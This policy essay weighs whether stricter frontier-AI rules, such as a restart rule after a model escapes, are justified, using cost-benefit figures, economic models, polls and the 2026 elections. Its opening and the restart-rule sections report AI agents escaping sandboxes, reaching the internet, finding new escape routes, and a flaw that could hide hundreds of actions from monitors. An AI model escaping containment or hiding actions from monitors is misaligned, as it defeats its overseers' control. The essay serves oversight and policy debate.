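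During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before resuming. It reported that the agents could not easily exploit any of the routes they found without its monitors noticing.

Outsiders can't yet confirm that the new defences are good enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the reviewers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production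 safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to give embedded outside evaluators "employee-like access", which would make such claims much easier to check. But OpenAI had already resumed training three weeks before the review was published, after deciding for itself that the defences were ready.

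## What would justify a rule that practitioners do not endorse?

When OpenAI resumed training in October, it decided how well its new defences worked and whether the remaining danger was acceptable. Its engineers were well placed to judge the defences, but whether the danger was acceptable is not a technical question, because other organisations would suffer if the defences failed.

Practitioners know the most about how frontier models behave and what tests can detect, but that knowledge gives them no special authority over how much risk the public should bear. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI's risks, and developers only moderately vulnerable. Many practitioners also have a financial stake in how much risk is allowed. A developer's employees may own shares in it, and a safety researcher's funding may depend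 on people taking the risks seriously.

The argument against overruling practitioners is that people who don't understand a technology write bad rules for it. A legislature that misunderstands how developers test their models could ban a harmless method and allow a dangerous one, or give companies a reason to stop looking for problems.

It matters why practitioners don't endorse a measure. If they say that inspectors could not detect a violation, lawmakers should take that very seriously. If they say that the measure would cost too much, they are weighing safety against other things, and voters are entitled to weigh these differently. Sometimes practitioners have not considered a measure yet, or are changing their minds. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* found little enthusiasm in 2023 for avoiding capability jumps, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reports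 that more than 1,300 computer scientists have since signed a letter urging the US government to support tools for pacing.

### Five conditions

A stronger measure has a good case if it meets five conditions:

1. A serious risk remains even when developers follow the agreed practices.
2. Developers have a reason not to remove that risk themselves.
3. The rule would reduce the risk by a mechanism that its supporters can spell out.
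4. No milder rule would do as well.
5. A regulator has the staff, access and powers to run it, or could soon get them.

The third and fourth resemble the proportionality test in European law, which requires a restriction to be suitable for its aim and no harsher than necessary. Failing the third is a reason to drop the rule, while failing the fifth is often a reason to build up a regulator before the rule takes effect.

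### How much risk the experts expect to remain

The best-known evidence on the first condition is the study by Saeri and colleagues. According to TechTarget, it came from MIT FutureTech, a research group, and the University of Queensland's School of Psychology. Commonwealth Bank of Australia supported the work. In the study, 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe by September 2030. Catastrophes included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

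The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments added no new AI safeguards. When they assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and the centralisation of power (11%). The first two had fallen from about 21%. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable.

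This supports the first condition, but less directly than it seems. The study did not define the pragmatic efforts, so one expert may have imagined voluntary audits and another a licensing agency. Three of the five remaining risks also have little to do with whether a developer tests its models well. A stricter rule on releases would do little about unemployment or data centres' energy use.

The percentages are also probably too high. Many of the experts volunteered, they rated only risks in their own fields, and earlier research found that specialists give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with a record of accuracy. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but those were for much larger catastrophes, such as one that kills 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which remedies would work or what they would cost, so their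 results can't satisfy the other conditions.

### The conditions applied to a restart rule

The restart rule from the Hugging Face case would require a developer to stop a test when a model escapes and get an independent inspector's approval before resuming.

The rule meets the first condition fairly well. OpenAI followed several of the agreed practices in July, and its agents escaped anyway. The damage was small, so the serious risk is that a more capable model might later do the same to a hospital or an electricity grid.

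The second condition is harder to judge. A developer that stops a test loses research time, while most of the harm from continuing would fall on others. OpenAI became more cautious after the attack, so a law would probably change less there than at a developer that has not yet had a public failure.

A model can't use a test to attack anyone while the test is stopped. But closing the known escape route is not enough to make a restart safe, since OpenAI's agents found a new one within days of the first repair. An inspector would have to try to break out, or watch the developer try, before approving the restart.

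Two milder rules could partly serve the same purpose. A duty to report within 72 hours would have alerted officials by 8 July, three days before the attack began, but would not have let them stop the test. Compulsory monitoring is more promising. If OpenAI is right that its current monitoring system would have raised the alarm in time, monitoring combined with a duty to stop might prevent most such attacks without an inspector. Lawmakers could therefore require monitoring for every risky test, and an inspector's approval only after a model has reached outside systems or taken control of the company's own servers.

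The rule does not yet meet the fifth condition. Inspectors would have to know each developer's systems and arrive within hours, but CAISI is a small unit. If they took a month, the rule would become a licensing requirement for research that nobody intended. The embedded evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised could carry out the inspections if a law gave them that duty and protected their independence. Congress could reasonably pass the narrower version now and start the inspection requirement once enough inspectors are in place.

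### Weighing the cost

A rule can meet all five conditions and still cost more than it is worth. The cost-benefit condition is

reduction in the chance of catastrophe × loss from the catastrophe > cost of the rule.

The cost of such a rule includes what companies and regulators spend, and the value lost when useful products arrive late or never. The cost and the reduction in risk must be measured over the same period.

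Suppose a rule costs $200 billion and is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would cost $50 trillion. The first figure is 0.4% of the second, so the rule is worth its cost only if it cuts the chance of the catastrophe by more than 0.4 percentage points. A cut from 2% to 1.6% would just break even. If the chance was only 0.3% to begin with, the rule would cost too much even if it removed the danger entirely.

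The answer depends heavily on the loss assumed. The economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that US agencies value a life at about $10 million or more when making safety policy. The table uses $10 million per life.

| Assumed loss | What it could represent | Cut needed to justify $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | The financial threshold for a catastrophe in the MIT-led survey | No cut is large enough |
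| $10 trillion | One million deaths | 2 percentage points |
| $50 trillion | The example above | 0.4 percentage points |
| $3,400 trillion | The deaths of all 340 million Americans | 0.006 percentage points |

A 10% chance of a "catastrophe", as the survey defines it, therefore isn't enough to determine whether a $200 billion rule is worthwhile. The experts may have had in mind a $100 billion cyberattack or a pandemic that killed millions, and people who disagree about an expensive rule are often picturing different disasters too.

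Nobody can measure a change of 0.4 percentage points in the chance of something that has never happened. It is more useful to work backwards from a rule's cost to the reduction in risk that would justify it, and then ask whether the rule's mechanism could plausibly achieve that reduction. If the restart rule cost $1 billion, it would have to cut the chance of a $50 trillion catastrophe by only 0.002 percentage points, or one in 50,000. That is a small reduction to require of a rule that applies when a developer has just lost control of a model. A worldwide cap on training would have to reduce the risk by much more to be justified.

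### What Jones's models find

In an earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. In his simpler model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Another year is worthwhile as long as

*δ* × *v* < *g*,

where *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth rate, and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 a person, so *v* is roughly 6. The left side is then 6% and the right side 10%, and society should go ahead. If the yearly chance of extinction were 2%, the left side would be 12%, and society should stop at once.

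As people get richer, they have more to lose and less use for extra income, so *v* rises. Society should stop when *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra income loses its value to people. If risk aversion is 1, society should continue for 40 years, until people are 55 times as rich, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

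Jones's second model treats AI as a single gamble, with all the risk at the start. It also allows for AI halving the death rate by improving medicine, so that people live for 200 years on average. The table shows the highest risk worth taking if AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year.

| Risk aversion | AI only raises growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
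| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives matter so much because they are the same kind of good as survival. Someone who is already rich gains little from more money but a great deal from another hundred years of life. If risk aversion were 2 and AI did not improve health, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only about 7%.

These figures are unsuitable as regulatory safety limits, because Jones says the yearly risks in his first model are "completely made up" and he treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He recognises that many people disagree with that assumption. But the models show why expertise in AI can't settle how much risk is acceptable. Two people who agree on every technical fact could accept very different risks because they differ in wealth or health. Jones expects poorer people to be more willing to gamble, whereas frontier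 developers' staff are mostly well paid.

In his 2025 paper, he estimates how much to spend on making AI safer, assuming that someone will build it anyway. If a person's life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year (about $290 billion for the United States) is justified, even without counting future generations. The exceptions are mainly cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

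This argument strongly supports a large effort but only weakly supports any particular rule, since a rule that did nothing about the danger would be a waste at any price. Jones assumes in his main case that half of the risk is avoidable, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. He has no data on either figure.

### Whether slowing down reduces the risk

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) separates two dangers that respond differently to delay. State hazard comes from having a model in use and builds up every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and depends on how far capabilities advance, however long that takes. Delay gives safety researchers more time before the next step, but it also prolongs people's exposure to the models already in use, so slower development is not necessarily safer.

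Suppose the current model carries a 0.5% chance of catastrophe for each month in use, and the next advance carries a 5% chance. If the advance takes six months, the total risk is about 8%. If it takes 12 months, the total rises to about 11% unless safety work improves. The delay would reduce the total risk only if safety researchers used the extra time to cut both dangers by more than 27%. A pause that leaves current models running unchanged, with no extra safety work, could therefore increase the risk.

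*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking computing power for more safety research from customers with taking it from research on new capabilities. At full speed, the paper's hypothetical developer uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, taking computing power from customers and doing much of the extra safety work early cuts it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, the same policy cuts it to 14%. The best rule tested that also slowed capability research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

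That result bears on the fourth condition, because a minimum budget for safety research might do nearly as well as a slowdown. Whether it would depends on how developers use their computing power. Gan reports that, according to one developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. At that level, the better option in the model is to cut capability research instead. The 75% and 25% are assumptions about an imaginary case, so neither they nor the improvements are estimates of real danger.

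*Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines whether two competing companies would slow down without being forced to. Each can choose any speed from a complete pause to a full race. When the danger is moderate, two outcomes are stable. In one, both companies race. In the other, the leader pauses when it gets too far ahead of safety research, until either the research or its rival catches up. Faster progress on safety does not remove the racing outcome.

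This is more hopeful than the one-off game in which a company always does better by going ahead. Companies that could reach the slower outcome might need only a trustworthy way to see what the other is doing, and a rule that provided this would be milder than a cap. But the model doesn't guarantee that they will choose the slower outcome, so lawmakers have a reason to help them coordinate.

### Acting before the evidence is in

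Supporters of precaution argue that when a harm is irreversible, as a pandemic would be, lawmakers should not wait for proof that it will happen. The first clear evidence of some dangers could be the catastrophe itself, and Congress can repeal a rule that turns out to be unnecessary.

Their opponents reply that delay also does irreversible harm. If a rule delays an AI-produced cancer treatment by two years, patients who could have been saved will die in the meantime, and Jones's figures on longer lives show how much such losses could matter. Rules are also hard to repeal, because people blame officials for accidents but rarely notice an invention that never arrived. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of sonic booms, and the ban was still in force 50 years later, although engineers had been designing quieter aircraft.

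Much of the dispute depends on how people learn about the danger. Gan cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman in which gradual adoption is best because society learns about a technology's risks over time. He also cites Gans, who finds that faster adoption is generally better if people learn from using the technology. Both kinds of learning happen with AI. Laboratory research takes time, but OpenAI discovered how agents escape by running them.

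Learning from mistakes in use works only while the mistakes are small, so the argument for precaution is much stronger for biological weapons and loss of control than for faulty customer service. Uncertainty about how well safety research works is not always a reason to wait. In Gan's model, a developer loses little by committing a fixed share of its resources to safety research before it knows how productive that research will be, unless the research also makes models more capable.

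### Triggers and expiry dates

A triggered rule is a compromise that lawmakers write in advance but that takes effect only if a specified event occurs, such as a model passing a threshold on a hacking test or an agent escaping its developer's control. If the $200 billion rule has a 10% chance of taking effect, its expected cost is $20 billion, and it needs to cut the overall chance of a $50 trillion catastrophe by only 0.04 percentage points to justify that cost.

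The saving is worthless if the trigger misses the dangerous models. A trigger based on capabilities is only as reliable as the tests used to measure them, and one based on accidents may activate the rule too late. The safest design uses several triggers that fail in different ways, and lets a regulator activate the rule temporarily when something unforeseen happens. Developers would dislike the uncertainty this power creates, so each temporary activation should lapse within weeks unless a court or legislature confirms it.

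An expiry date deals with the opposite problem, a rule that outlives its purpose. Lawmakers have to vote to keep the rule, so its supporters have to defend it again. Experience with expiry dates is mixed. The US ban on assault weapons expired in 2004, after ten years, because Congress did not renew it. Congress repeatedly extended several expiring surveillance powers in the Patriot Act before letting them lapse in 2020. In both cases, politics influenced the outcome at least as much as evidence about whether the law worked.

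Expiry dates would be more useful for AI if the law also required someone to collect the evidence. Under the restart rule, inspectors could record how often models escaped, how long each approval took and whether the same escape route reopened. After three years, Congress would know whether inspectors had found anything the developers had missed. For a rule against a very rare catastrophe, three years without one would show very little, so a longer term makes more sense, with a review of whether the original reasons still apply.

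### What voters say they want

Voters are among the people who would bear the risk, so their views matter for how much of it is acceptable. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, published its own poll of 1,007 likely US voters from 10 and 11 June 2026. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points and these results:

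| Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% to 22% |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% to 24% |

The margins are too large for sampling error to explain, but the wording may explain part of them. The question on standards mentioned preventing AI from creating biological weapons or evading human control, and few people would choose an option that seems to allow either.

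Another pair of answers shows how much the wording matters. Eighty-two percent of voters agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled, but only 21% preferred a ban on systems more powerful than today's to mandatory standards. Voters may see a real difference between a condition and a ban. But people also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so the forced-choice questions are better evidence.

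None of these questions included a tradeoff. A voter who wants mandatory standards might reconsider if they delayed a medical treatment or made software more expensive. The poll is good evidence that the public does not want to leave frontier AI to voluntary practices, which is relevant to who should decide, but it is not evidence that a licence or a restart rule would work.

### What the November elections changed

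Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. Stevenson (2026), in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, reports that they will have 56 senators, including two independents who sit with them, and cites an NBC News estimate of 259 House seats. The new Congress convenes in January 2027.

Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so the Democrats would need four Republicans even if every Democrat agreed. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* quotes Donald Trump's recent statement that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", so a strict law would probably need enough votes to override a veto. That takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House.

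Democrats are also divided. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to start with a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, has proposed enforceable federal standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, hearings and demands for documents will probably come first, and a federal law overriding state AI laws has become much less likely. Bipartisan bills, such as the AI Kill Switch Act, have better prospects than a licensing regime.

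The midterm elections were not a vote on frontier AI. In an NBC News exit poll cited by MeriTalk, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but they could have been thinking of electricity bills. Local measures on data centres came closest to a direct vote on AI. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* reports that 21 of the restrictions that passed were in Ohio, and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules.

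Congress can do some things without overriding a veto. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants much stricter rules, suggests attaching money for CAISI to a bill that the president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill. That would help almost any stronger measure meet the fifth condition. He also wants Congress to make developers' staff testify under oath about safety tests and current training runs, which would produce evidence on the first two conditions.

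The elections changed which rules can pass, but not how well any of them would work. If regulators were unable to run a licensing scheme in October, more support in Congress does not improve its design. Nor does Trump's veto show that a rule would be harmful. Political feasibility is a good reason to choose between measures of similar merit, or to pass a modest rule now while building support for a stronger one.

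Wiblin expects that only another shocking incident would produce the votes for much stricter rules, and wants supporters to draft them beforehand. That is sensible, because a frightened Congress may have only days to choose a bill. Opponents have just as much reason to prepare, since a ban that prevents nothing might pass after a disaster as easily as a rule that would have prevented the disaster.
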